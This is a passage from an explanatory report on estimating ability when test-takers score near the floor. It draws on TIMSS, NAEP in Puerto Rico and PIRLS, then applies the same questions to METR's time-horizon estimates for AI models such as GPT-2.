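$$p(\theta \mid x, z) \propto L(x \mid \theta) \times N\bigl(\theta;\ \mu(z), \sigma^2\bigr)$$

The five plausible values are drawn from this posterior. A student's answers narrow the distribution considerably if the student is in the middle of the scale. For a student at the floor, the likelihood is nearly flat across low abilities, so the posterior stays close to the prior, and the score depends mostly on how students with similar backgrounds in the same country performed.

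Suppose two students each get five of the 20 multiple-choice items right. The first student's background predicts an ability of −2 and the second's predicts −4, and both priors have a standard deviation of 1. The first student's posterior has a mean of −2.51 and a standard deviation of 0.79. The second's has a mean of −4.06 and a standard deviation of 0.96, so that student's 20 answers have barely changed the prior.

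The two posterior means are 1.55 logits apart, although the students got the same score on the same items. In the conversion Fishbein and colleagues used for eighth-grade mathematics, one logit is about 123 TIMSS points, so the difference would be about 190 points, which is more than the gap between the published averages of Singapore and Kazakhstan.

Bezirhan and von Davier acknowledge that it may seem counterintuitive for students with the same answers to receive different scores. They stress that plausible values are meant for studying groups and shouldn't be used as individual test scores. If the regression describes a group well, draws that are too high for some members balance draws that are too low for others. Using background data also reduces bias in comparisons between groups within a country.

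### What the scores can support

Using plausible values in a country's average is easiest to justify when few students are at the floor. If the model placed every student below the guessing line 100 points too high, correcting the error would lower Singapore's average by only 1 point, but Brazil's by 18, Kuwait's by 20 and Côte d'Ivoire's by 63. In logits, 100 points is about 0.8, well within the 2.5-logit spread of estimates that different methods gave for failing all 20 programming problems. The items can't rule out an error of this size for students so far below the items' difficulty.

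The published standard errors don't reflect the problem. TIMSS reports a standard error of 4.9 points for both Côte d'Ivoire's average and Romania's, although only 5% of Romanian students were below the guessing line. Standard errors are calculated as if the model were correct, but the model's assumptions matter far more in Côte d'Ivoire, where it fills in most of the distribution, than in Romania, where it fills in a small part.

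One of those assumptions is that abilities are normally distributed around the predicted value. Bezirhan and von Davier write that a national population may contain distinct groups, which can make its distribution lopsided or heavy-tailed. TIMSS can relax the assumption of normality when it estimates item difficulties, but not in the regression that produces plausible values. Background variables can account for some of the differences between groups. But if a country has many children who have learned very little mathematics and the questionnaire doesn't identify them, the model may estimate their abilities as too close to everyone else's.

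Côte d'Ivoire's results still show that its students were on average far below the level of the test, and a 63-point error would not change that. They don't show precisely how far its average score is from another country's, so TIMSS's separate listing is a reasonable way to report them.

In *Floor effects and the comparability of developing country student test scores*, Gustafsson (2020) analysed primary-school data from TIMSS and from regional surveys in Latin America and Africa. He found that floor effects did not substantially change the order of countries. A country with many students at the floor usually has a low average by any method. But the effects were large enough to undermine monitoring of countries' progress over time.

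In the 20-item example, a student whose ability rises from −5 to −3 gains about 246 points on the TIMSS scale, but the expected score rises only from 5.1 to 5.7.

Ability is hardest to estimate for individual students. Gustafsson found that the Latin American survey LLECE classed many students as proficient even though their scores were effectively zero after adjustment for guessing. SCOPE reports that in the 2013 round, three-quarters of the students who did no better than guessing on the multiple-choice questions counted as proficient in reading. In every country, and in both subjects and grades, more students had guessing-level scores than the survey officially placed below the minimum proficiency level.

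Such students may well have reached the survey's cut-off score, but their answers don't show that they can read. About 10% of students who guess blindly on the 20-item test would get eight or more right. A student who scores at guessing level might also be a competent reader who had a bad day or rushed the test, so labeling them "not proficient" would require evidence beyond their answers too.

Gustafsson recommends adding easier multiple-choice items or more questions with written answers. Easier items are simpler to introduce, and TIMSS included them in a separate test called TIMSS Numeracy. Students rarely pass by luck when they have to write their answers, but written questions don't help a tester distinguish between students who can answer none of them. SCOPE suggests as a rough guide that the average student should be able to answer at least half the questions, which generally keeps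 the share of students at the floor to 10% or less.

### Scoring a single AI model

AI models can also guess at random, which keeps their expected accuracy on multiple-choice questions above zero. For this reason, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the three-parameter model to whole benchmarks. It also adapts an earlier method that predicts benchmark scores from the logarithm of a model's size. Size could supply a prior when a model's test result gives little information about its ability, as questionnaire answers do for TIMSS students.

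TIMSS samples students from a defined national population, and the regression uses other students from the same country. For an AI model, it is less clear which other models should supply the prediction. A developer could compare a model that failed every item with models of the same size, earlier models from the same company, or models trained on similar data. Each group could have a different average ability, and because the model got no items right, the choice of group would largely determine the estimate. Even with a good comparison group, the estimate could be wrong for the one model the developer wants to measure, and that error would not be averaged out across a group.

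## Easier questions for Puerto Rico and in TIMSS Numeracy

If a test includes enough easy questions, weak students answer some correctly, and the tester relies less on predictions based on other students' results. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which measures what US students know in mathematics and other subjects, added easier questions after years of trouble scoring students in Puerto Rico. TIMSS introduced an easier fourth-grade test in 2015.

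### NAEP's first three attempts

NAEP reports group averages on a scale from 0 to 500. Federal law made taking part in its mathematics assessment a condition of some school funding, so in 2003 about 3,000 students in each of grades 4 and 8 took it in Puerto Rico, a US territory where schools teach in Spanish. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs NAEP, had the questions translated. NCES's *Technical Report of the NAEP Mathematics Assessment in Puerto Rico* (2007) gives these results for grade 4:

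| Type of question | Average score, Puerto Rico | Average score, nation | Unanswered, Puerto Rico | Unanswered, nation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 34% | 58% | 16% | 4% |
| Short written answer | 15% | 50% | 39% | 9% |
| Long written answer | 5% | 29% | 59% | 22% |

Guessing probably explains why Puerto Rico looks closer to the nation on multiple-choice questions. If students who didn't know an answer picked one of four options at random, Puerto Rico's score of 34% would mean that 12% knew the answer, and the nation's 58% would mean that 44% did. Those figures are close to the results for short written answers. The calculation is this report's own, and it is rough because some questions had five options and students left some questions blank.

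NCES didn't report the 2003 results that year. Before the 2005 assessment, it revised the translation, gave students ten more minutes for each of the two sections and told them to skip questions they couldn't answer. On questions that appeared in both years, fourth-graders left 11% blank in 2005, down from 25% in 2003, but their average score rose by only about two percentage points. Lack of time and unfamiliar instructions had therefore not been the main problem.

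NCES eventually published scores for both years. Puerto Rico's fourth-graders averaged 179 in 2003 and 183 in 2005, compared with 234 and 237 nationally. Its eighth-graders averaged 212 and 218, compared with 276 and 278. The standard errors for Puerto Rico were about one point, but they did not include the error from linking the results to the NAEP scale, because nobody had worked out how to estimate it for NAEP.

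In 2007 NCES published no scale score for Puerto Rico. According to the National Assessment Governing Board's *NAEP Assessment of Mathematics in Puerto Rico*, the procedures for comparing years could not produce stable estimates. NCES instead reported the share of points students earned, which was 26% in grade 4 and 25% in grade 8, compared with 55% and 51% nationally. In *Puerto Rico Attains Low NAEP Scores*, Manzo (2008) reports that NCES associate commissioner Peggy Carr called the reliability of the scale-score estimate "pretty unstable" but said this did not reflect a problem with the quality of the assessment.

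### Translation, misfit and difficulty

Puerto Rico's education secretary, Rafael Aragunde-Torres, blamed the translation and cultural differences for some of the low scores. NCES had already looked into this because many questions showed item misfit, meaning that students did better or worse on them than NCES predicted from their overall ability, using the national sample. It considered three explanations: translation errors, differences in what schools had taught by that grade, and a test that was too difficult.

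A badly translated question can be hard for a student who knows the mathematics, and a question on multiplying fractions is hard for a good student whose school teaches the topic a year later. A question that is simply too difficult may fit the statistical model's predictions perfectly, because the model predicts that almost everyone will fail it and almost everyone does, but the students' answers still give little information about how weak they are.

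A translation company reviewed the 2003 questions for NCES, and even severe translation errors did not account for most of the misfit. NCES then removed every problematic question, about 30% of the total on average, and recalculated the scores. Puerto Rico's averages rose by two to three points. The gap with the nation was 54 to 64 points, so the misfitting questions explained very little of it.

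Some of the misfit may have come from the questions' difficulty. NCES removed questions on which strong and weak Puerto Rican students did about equally well. A hard multiple-choice question can produce that pattern when most of the correct answers are lucky guesses. For the 2003 grade 4 test, 79% of the questions NCES removed were multiple choice, compared with 57% of those it kept. For 2005, the figures were 92% and 56%.

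Removing bad questions could not solve the problem of difficulty, because it added nothing that weak students could answer.

### The Knowledge and Skills Appropriate questions

After meeting with educators from Puerto Rico and a panel of experts, NAEP officials decided against a full assessment there in 2009 and ran research studies instead. According to the National Assessment Governing Board, a major conclusion was that the existing questions did not test the skills most Puerto Rican students had. NAEP's developers therefore wrote new questions on the less complex skills in the same mathematics framework, which sets out what NAEP should cover. They called the project Knowledge and Skills Appropriate, or KaSA.

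In 2011 students in Puerto Rico and on the US mainland took the KaSA questions alongside regular ones, and NCES was able to calculate a scale score for Puerto Rico. It repeated the exercise in 2013 before publishing either year's results. *NAEP Mathematics in Puerto Rico*, from the Nation's Report Card, gives the same averages for both years, 182 for grade 4 and 218 for grade 8. About 4,600 fourth-graders and 5,200 eighth-graders took part in 2013.

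The matching averages suggest that the method gives repeatable results. They are weaker evidence that the scores are correct, because an error in the link between the new questions and the old scale could affect both years.

Puerto Rico's students did about as poorly with the easier questions as they had before. In 2013, 89% of fourth-graders and 95% of eighth-graders were below NAEP's "Basic" level, compared with 88% and 94% in 2005. A student who answers only easy questions correctly still gets a low score on the NAEP scale. The averages were within a point of those for 2005. NCES warns against comparing results from before and after the change, so the similarity could be a coincidence, but there is no sign in it that the earlier averages were far off.

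The added sections let NCES rely more on the scores. NCES's *Puerto Rico Mathematics Studies* explains that they gave relatively small margins of error and allowed meaningful comparisons with the mainland and between years. NCES has included Puerto Rico in its regular mathematics results since 2015, and used the added sections in every round through 2024. In 2007 it had been unable to report a change in either direction, but in 2024 it reported a higher fourth-grade average than in 2022.

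### How linking works

Linking places results from different tests on one scale. The National Academy of Education's *Comparability Across Different Assessment Systems* (2020) describes the ideal as a guarantee that students with the same score on the same scale have the same proficiency. In a small example of the procedure, with newly calculated figures, every student has an ability of 0 in the stronger group and −3 in the weaker group. The regular items have a difficulty of 0, and the easier items have a difficulty of −3.

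The tester begins by giving both sets of items to both groups. No student has to answer every item, as long as the booklets overlap enough to connect them all. With open-answer items and a slope of 1, the pass rates are as follows:

| Group | Regular items | Easier items |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 50% | 95% |
| Weaker | 5% | 50% |

Next, the tester estimates all the difficulties together. In the stronger group, the odds of passing are 1 to 1 on a regular item and about 20 to 1 on an easier one. The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so the easier items are three logits below the regular ones. In the weaker group, the odds are 1 to 20 on a regular item and 1 to 1 on an easier one, which gives the same distance.

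Before going further, the tester checks that agreement by comparing each item's actual pass rate at different levels of ability with the rate the model predicts. If an item works differently in the two groups, the tester can stop using it as a link.

Finally, the tester places the weaker group on the original scale. Its students pass half of the easier items, so their ability equals the difficulty already found for those items, −3.

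The stronger group's answers to the easier items are important, even though those items are meant for weaker students. Without these answers, the tester would have to estimate the difference in difficulty between the easier and regular items from the weaker group alone, which passes few regular items. Guessing makes this harder, because if the regular items had four options, about five in six of the weaker group's passes on them would be lucky guesses, compared with one in five of the stronger group's. Giving the KaSA questions on the mainland also let NCES compare how they worked there and in Puerto Rico.

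The check cannot detect a translation that makes every item harder by the same amount. Suppose it adds half a logit to each item's difficulty for the weaker group. The group's pass rates fall to 3% on the harder set and 38% on the easier set, but the two sets are still three logits apart, so no item stands out. The tester then estimates the group's ability at −3.5 logits, mistaking the translation's effect for lower ability. NCES's studies of item misfit therefore could not completely rule out Aragunde-Torres's explanation.

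Random assignment can reveal such a shift. The international reading survey PIRLS used it in 2021, when about half of its countries moved from paper to computers. *Implementing the PIRLS 2021 Achievement Scaling Methodology*, by Yin, Bezirhan and colleagues, reports that each of these countries also gave paper booklets to an equivalent sample of 1,500 students. The analysts assumed that the two samples had the same ability, but not that a question was equally hard in both formats. A similar study of NAEP's translation would need students who could take the test equally well in English and Spanish.

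### When easy and hard items measure different abilities

Linking also assumes that easy and hard items measure the same ability. Suppose the easier items need only arithmetic, while the regular ones need reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Suppose also that the stronger students have an ability of 0 in both, while the weaker students have an ability of −3 in arithmetic and −5 in reasoning.

On a test with 20 items of each kind, a weaker student passes ten easier items on average and almost no regular ones. The model assumes a single ability and estimates it at about −3.1 for such a student, which is nearly two logits too high as a measure of reasoning. If the student's arithmetic improved by one logit and their reasoning did not improve, the estimate would still rise by almost 0.8.

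The error would be hard to see in one student's record. A student with an ability of −3.1 would fail all 20 regular items 43% of the time, so a complete failure on them would not look suspicious. With 1,000 students, the tester would expect about 830 passes on the regular items but find only about 130, which would expose the error. A similar error could go unnoticed when evaluators use short software tasks to place a weak AI model on a scale built for longer ones, because a single model, like a single student, may not provide enough results to reveal it.

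School mathematics only roughly fits the assumption of a single ability. In 2003 Puerto Rico's fourth-graders were 21 percentage points behind the nation in geometry but 35 behind in data analysis and probability. A set of easier questions with more geometry could have given them a higher score. Taking the KaSA questions from NAEP's existing framework was a sensible precaution, but simple and complex questions from the same framework may still need different skills.

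### TIMSS Numeracy

TIMSS Numeracy, introduced in 2015, was a fourth-grade mathematics test with easier numbers and more straightforward procedures. Foy and Yin, in *Scaling the TIMSS 2015 Achievement Data*, explain how TIMSS linked it to the regular scale. Of its 124 items, 22 also appeared in the regular test, and TIMSS had already estimated their difficulties from data on 41 countries. To link the tests, it kept 21 of those difficulties fixed and estimated the rest from about 40,700 students in the seven countries that took the new test. It estimated the difficulty of the other shared item again because that item behaved differently in the two tests.

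KaSA's design was more secure than that of TIMSS Numeracy in one respect, because mainland students also took the new questions. Students in most TIMSS countries never took the Numeracy items, so the link depended on whether the shared items worked the same way for students in the seven Numeracy countries as for everyone else.

Random assignment provided a separate check. Fourth-graders in Bahrain, Indonesia, Iran, Kuwait and Morocco were randomly assigned to the regular test or the easier one, so the two groups in each country should have had about the same average ability. A large difference in their scores would have suggested a fault in the link or in how TIMSS scored students at the floor. SCOPE, drawing on Gustafsson's research, describes the differences as "barely noticeable".

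Gustafsson found that the easier test, TIMSS Numeracy, greatly reduced floor effects. The number of countries that TIMSS flagged for having too many students below its guessing threshold fell from five in 2011 to two in 2015, and SCOPE attributes this largely to the new test. This comparison is weaker evidence than the random assignment, because the two rounds tested different students in a different set of countries.

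Easier items can make individual students' scores much more precise without changing the group's average. Suppose 1,000 students all have an ability of −3 and take 20 open-answer items of difficulty 0. About 380 of them fail every item, but together the students pass about 950 times in 20,000 attempts. A tester who knows that they all have the same ability can estimate it from these results with a standard error of only 0.03 logits. Replacing half of the items with ones of difficulty −3 would hardly change the estimated average. It would reduce the expected number of students who fail every item to less than one, and reduce the standard error for an individual student from about 1.05 to 0.58 logits.

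Estimating the average precisely requires knowing how ability varies within the group. If half of the students were at −2.26 and the other half at −10, they would pass the hard items just as often overall, although their average ability would be −6.1. Easier items would help the tester tell this mixed group from the original one, because the mixed group would pass only 34% of them instead of 50%. The small score differences in the five TIMSS countries therefore support the averages from the regular test, but they don't show that TIMSS could have estimated each weak student's ability accurately without easier items.

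The easier test did not help all students equally. SCOPE reports that, after adjusting for guessing, far fewer of the less disadvantaged students (those with more books at home) had an effective score of zero on TIMSS Numeracy than on the regular test. The most disadvantaged students may have needed even easier questions.

### Matching the difficulty to the country

PIRLS also offered easier tests, prePIRLS in 2011 and PIRLS Literacy in 2016. They improved measurement of weak readers but did not improve it for countries whose students were near the top of the scale. In 2021 PIRLS replaced the separate tests with one group-adaptive assessment, which matches the difficulty to a country's population instead of to each student.

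Yin and colleagues describe 18 reading texts, six each at an easy, medium and difficult level. PIRLS combined them into 18 booklets of two texts each. The nine easier booklets had two easy texts or an easy and a medium one, and the nine harder booklets had two difficult texts or a medium and a difficult one. Every country used all 18 booklets, but countries with weaker readers gave out more of the easier ones.

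This keeps the tests connected, because some students in every country attempt each text. It also gives PIRLS data on how students in strong countries do on easy texts, which TIMSS Numeracy did not collect for its new items. But the design requires a reasonable guess at the population's ability before the test begins. PIRLS based the proportions on countries' results in earlier rounds.

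## GPT-2 on METR's software tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wanted to know how fast AI had improved at software work since 2019, but the early models failed almost all of its tasks. It therefore added easier tasks that take people only a few seconds, which let it estimate the ability of GPT-2, a model OpenAI announced in 2019.

### The time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

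METR had professionals attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to its passes and failures:

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta(\ln h - \ln t))}$$

Here $h$ is the model's horizon, $t$ is the task's length and $\beta$ is the slope. The formula is the two-parameter model with $\ln h$ as the ability and $\ln t$ as the difficulty. Unlike the usual version, METR's takes difficulties from human completion times instead of estimating them from the models' results, and it gives a slope to each model instead of each task.

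With a slope of 1, a model with a one-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour one. With a slope of 0.5, the chances are 67% and 33%. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. Under the formula, this implies slopes of about 0.8 to 1.

### Tasks that take seconds

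METR's longer tasks came from two suites. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which each take people between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. GPT-3 failed every task in both suites, and GPT-3.5 passed 1% of the HCAST tasks.

METR could not run GPT-2 on these suites because the model can't take in enough text at once to work with METR's agent software. Kwa and colleagues instead assigned it zeros, reasoning that the far more capable GPT-3 had scored zero. This guess is reasonable, and it makes almost no difference to the results, because a model with a two-second horizon and a slope of 1 would have only a 0.8% chance of completing a four-minute task.

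To measure the early models, METR used 66 Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), each a single step of software work that takes a person 1 to 30 seconds. Some are multiple-choice questions, such as which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Others ask for one missing word of code or the answer to a simple sum. The developers wrote 71 tasks without looking at any model's results, then removed those that more than one person had failed during timing.

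The table gives average pass rates from Kwa and colleagues. METR could no longer access the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it tested the closest available substitutes.

| Model | SWAA (1–30 seconds) | HCAST (1 minute–30 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | not run |
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% |
| o1 | 100% | 54% |

GPT-2 passes some SWAA tasks and fails others, so the likelihood has a peak, and METR estimates the model's horizon at 2 seconds. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the paper, has a horizon of 110 minutes. Across all the models from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

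Guessing probably makes the estimate for GPT-2 somewhat too high, because some SWAA questions have four options and METR's formula has no guessing parameter. Kwa and colleagues say that this affects only GPT-2 and GPT-3 and does not meaningfully change their results. As a rough estimate, if all the tasks near two seconds had four options, a model that passed half of them would have solved only a third without guessing. With a slope of 1, its horizon would then be one second instead of two. An error of one doubling is large for GPT-2's own estimate but small in a trend that covers about 12 doublings.

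### A reanalysis without the early models

In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (May 2025), the pseudonymous abstractapplic tried to reproduce METR's trend using only tasks that had never been public, out of concern that models might have seen the public ones in training. The reanalysis left out SWAA, and without it GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had no recorded successes. Their horizons were undefined, so abstractapplic dropped all three. Including them had produced many software warnings and a nonsensical forecast.

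On the trend from the remaining models, AI would be able to complete month-long tasks in mid-2039, about a decade later than on the trend from the full data. METR researcher Megan Kinniment replied that SWAA was private too, and that removing it also removed the early models and made the trend much more sensitive to noise in the others. When abstractapplic restored SWAA and the three models, the forecast moved to mid-2030.

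Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, estimated how much precision the reanalysis had lost. Cutting the tasks from 170 to 32 widens the error bars by about $\sqrt{170/32}$, or 2.3 times. Losing the early models shortens the period from six years to two, which triples the error in the trend's slope. Together, these changes make the error bars 6.9 times wider. When Kwa fitted the 2024–2025 trend to the private HCAST tasks alone, the 80% interval for month-long tasks ran from early 2026 to mid-2047.

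METR had the same problem before it built SWAA. Kinniment described an early graph that used only HCAST and models released within six months of each other. Extending its trend by one year gave a 95% interval for the horizon that ran from 30 minutes to two years.

### What the failures alone support

Dropping the three models discards some information, because a model that fails every long task must have a fairly short horizon. The upper bound on that horizon depends on the slope. Suppose a suite has ten tasks at each of ten lengths, doubling from one minute to 512 minutes, and a model fails all 100. The bounds below are new calculations for this suite, which is a simplified version of METR's longer tasks.

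| Slope | Upper bound on the horizon (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 seconds |
| 0.8 | 4.8 seconds |
| 1 | 9.5 seconds |
| 2 | 30 seconds |
| Unknown | 1 minute |

If the slope is shallow, success declines slowly as tasks get longer, so a model with a ten-second horizon should still pass some one-minute tasks. Failing all 100 tasks is then strong evidence of a much shorter horizon. If the slope is very steep, a model could fail them all even with a horizon just under one minute.

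Failures alone can't determine the slope either, because for any horizon below one minute, a steeper slope makes the failures more likely. A tester who knows nothing about the slope can conclude little more than that the horizon is shorter than the shortest task. If the horizon were above one minute, the model would have at least an even chance of passing each of the ten one-minute tasks, and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing all ten.

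Even that bound depends on having several tasks at the shortest length. With only one task at each length, the bound for an unknown slope rises to about 2.4 minutes. HCAST consists mainly of tasks longer than four minutes, so failing every task in it would support a looser bound than failing every task in the simplified suite.

If a model failed each of the 100 tasks eight times and the attempts were independent, the bound for a slope of 1 would fall from 9.5 seconds to 1.1 seconds. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a model's attempts at one task usually end the same way. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of attempts were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Eight failures at one task are therefore much weaker evidence than failures at eight different tasks.

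An upper bound on a model's time horizon can still help estimate a trend. Suppose GPT-3's failures put its horizon below one minute. METR (2026) lists an original estimate of 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, which came out a little under three years later. The horizon must then have doubled at least 2.4 times, or at least once every 14 months on average. An analyst could use this limit by keeping GPT-3 in the regression as a censored observation. But the failures set no upper limit on the growth rate, because GPT-3's horizon could have been a thousandth of a second. METR needed SWAA to rule out very rapid growth.

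### Whether short and long tasks share a scale

GPT-2's estimate is comparable with later ones only if SWAA and the longer tasks measure the same ability. The link between TIMSS Numeracy and the regular test rests on the same assumption. METR's data give some reason to doubt it for SWAA and the longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues report an abrupt change in success rates between SWAA and HCAST that the fitted curves don't follow well. There is also a gap in task lengths, since most SWAA tasks take 2 to 15 seconds and few HCAST tasks take less than four minutes.

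GPT-3.5 falls into this gap. It passed nearly everything on one suite and nearly nothing on the other, so its horizon is probably between several seconds and a few minutes, but there are no tasks in that range to narrow the estimate.

The models' scores can't provide a good check on the link between SWAA and HCAST. In Puerto Rico, NCES could compare how two groups of students did on both easy and regular questions, but none of METR's models scored between 5% and 95% on both suites. The estimated difference in difficulty between the suites therefore depends mostly on the human completion times, which METR measured differently for each suite.

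METR employees timed themselves on SWAA with a web app that started the clock after they had read the general instructions. Outside contractors attempted the HCAST tasks, and on those lasting 5 to 15 minutes they spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If the contractors would have taken twice as long as the employees on SWAA, GPT-2's horizon would double to four seconds, and there would be 6.3 doublings between GPT-2 and GPT-4 instead of 7.3.

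ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined errors in the human times more generally. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error changes the doubling time if it affects only short or only long tasks, but not if it multiplies every horizon by the same amount. ErnestScribbler could not test one case of the first kind, in which stronger people had attempted the harder tasks.

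The longer tasks also require a skill that SWAA doesn't test. On HCAST, a model has to operate a computer by issuing commands in a set format, whereas on SWAA it only has to answer a prompt. Kwa and colleagues show GPT-3 getting the format wrong even after a reminder, so some of its failures may be weak evidence about whether it could do the underlying work. This extra requirement may partly explain the abrupt change between the suites. If so, estimates from SWAA overstate the early models' horizons for work that requires using tools.

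*How to game the METR plot* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a related objection. METR had plotted each task's average pass rate against the logarithm of its length and found that a straight line fit well. The post argues that the line fits only the SWAA tasks, and that a line through the longer tasks alone would be almost vertical.

A reader checked this by removing SWAA from the data. The average pass rate then fell by 7.6 percentage points with each doubling of task length, compared with 7.2 points in the full data, so the critic was wrong about the slope. However, the line explained only 51% of the variation between tasks, down from 83%. A member of METR's team replied that this was to be expected, because length explains less of the variation when tasks differ less in length.

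The similar slopes are fairly good evidence that SWAA tasks are about as easy as the trend in the longer tasks would predict. But the pass rates are averages over all the models, and the later models pass almost every SWAA task, so the averages could follow a straight line even if the pass rates of GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not. The reader also tried a curve that could level off below 100%. Without SWAA, it levelled off at 70% for the shortest tasks, which looked clearly wrong, so the longer tasks alone were a poor guide to pass rates on tasks that take a few seconds.

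Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models and fitted a flexible curve relating it to human time. The curve hardly rises between two and 30 minutes but is close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

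This affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes most, and some of their new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. GPT-2's two-second horizon is well below the flat region, but the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 ends inside it. Horizons in this region are harder to interpret because a small change in ability can change the estimate by several minutes. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability directly, without converting it to human time, the result closely matched METR's original trend. METR's horizons may therefore be a better measure of relative ability than of the task lengths that models can handle.

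### Extending the later trend back to 2019

Kwa and colleagues also checked SWAA by leaving it out and testing whether the later trend predicted the earlier one. Using only HCAST, RE-Bench and models from 2023 to 2025, they found that the horizon doubled every 172 days, compared with 207 days for the full data, which starts in 2019. The difference is within the margin of error, and they conclude that the trends agree.

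The check works reasonably well for GPT-2, which came out 1,489 days before GPT-4. Starting from GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes and halving it every 172 days gives GPT-2 a horizon of 0.8 seconds, while halving it every 207 days gives 2.2 seconds. Both are new calculations that start from GPT-4's own estimate instead of the trend line. Both results are within a factor of three of METR's figure of two seconds, which is close for a calculation that covers more than seven doublings.

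METR's later data agree less well. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks instead of 170. With the new tasks, GPT-4's estimated horizon fell to 3.5 minutes, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened to 131 days. The same calculation then gives GPT-2 a horizon of 0.08 seconds. A doubling time of 161 days, the slow end of METR's 95% interval, still gives only 0.35 seconds.

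Progress may have sped up after 2023, as METR suggests, in which case the recent trend should not be extended so far back. Or the horizons estimated for the early models using SWAA may be too long. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the evidence for slower progress before 2023 depends heavily on SWAA.

METR did not re-estimate GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 for version 1.1, because they would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets models use tools. It kept their old values, and the doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. Keeping the old value should matter little for GPT-2, because its estimate comes from SWAA and all the added tasks came from HCAST, where it would almost certainly have failed.

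In the exchange with abstractapplic, Kwa thought another benchmark was unlikely to change GPT-2's or GPT-3's horizon by something like a factor of ten. An error that large would substantially change the estimated growth rate. If GPT-2's horizon was two seconds and GPT-4's was 5.4 minutes, the horizon doubled every 6.7 months between the two models. The doubling time would be 4.6 months if GPT-2's horizon were 0.2 seconds, and 12 months if it were 20 seconds. Growth is fast in all three cases, but the estimated rate depends largely on SWAA.

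### How the slope changes the horizon

Even a model that passes some tasks can have an uncertain slope, which can affect its horizon. In March 2026 METR reported that its fit had mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. The penalty tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, with less effect on models in between. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

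The effect goes in opposite directions because METR tests weak models on tasks longer than their horizons and strong models on tasks shorter than theirs. Suppose a weak model passes 10% of one-minute tasks. Its horizon must be shorter than a minute, and the slope determines how much shorter. The formula gives 6.7 seconds with a slope of 1 and 0.7 seconds with a slope of 0.5. Now suppose a strong model passes 90% of one-hour tasks. Its horizon is nine hours with a slope of 1 and 81 hours with a slope of 0.5. If a suite has tasks both shorter and longer than a model's horizon, the results determine the 50% point fairly well and the slope matters less.

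The two-second estimate for GPT-2 dates from 2025, when METR still used the penalty, which may have made the estimate too low. The effect was probably small, because GPT-2 passed 40% of the SWAA tasks and its horizon is within the range of those tasks' lengths.

### When strong models fail easy tasks

Easy tasks make it possible to measure weak models, but they can distort the estimates for strong ones. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but real models occasionally do. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on a set of tasks and the model achieves 90%, the likelihood falls steeply, so the best fit has a shallower slope. For a model that passes most of the suite, this lengthens the estimated horizon.

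METR demonstrated this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time. METR changed the model's record so that every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a pass. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, yet the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The estimated task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time nearly doubled, to over two hours.

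These figures imply, by METR's formula, that the slope rose from about 0.6 to a little over 0.9. The model should fail a five-second task about once in 200 attempts under the shallower curve and about once in 3,500 under the steeper one. A few careless mistakes are plausible under the shallower curve but very unlikely under the steeper one, so they lower the estimated slope.

This change substantially reduced the horizon of only one of the models METR examined, Opus 4.6. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there were few failures on long tasks to constrain that end of the curve. SWAA was probably not the main cause of the distortion, because METR found that dropping it changed the horizons in the note by less than 10%. Most of the distortion must then have come from failures on HCAST tasks lasting one to 15 minutes. The note covers models from GPT-4 onwards, so it doesn't contradict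 the finding that the early models can't be measured without SWAA.

METR tried several alternatives that are less sensitive to such failures. One caps the chance of passing any task at 99.5%, another uses a curve that approaches 100% more slowly, and a third comes from survival analysis. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

A single slope shared by all the models predicted best of the alternatives, and was also one of the simplest. METR tested each method by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting the curves to the rest and predicting the results on the missing family. It first tried pulling each model's slope towards the average, and the predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, until all the slopes were equal. The estimates of the individual slopes were apparently so noisy that using them made the predictions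 worse. Nguyen and Fithian also found that the shared slope predicted better than METR's original method, on 11 of their 12 measures.

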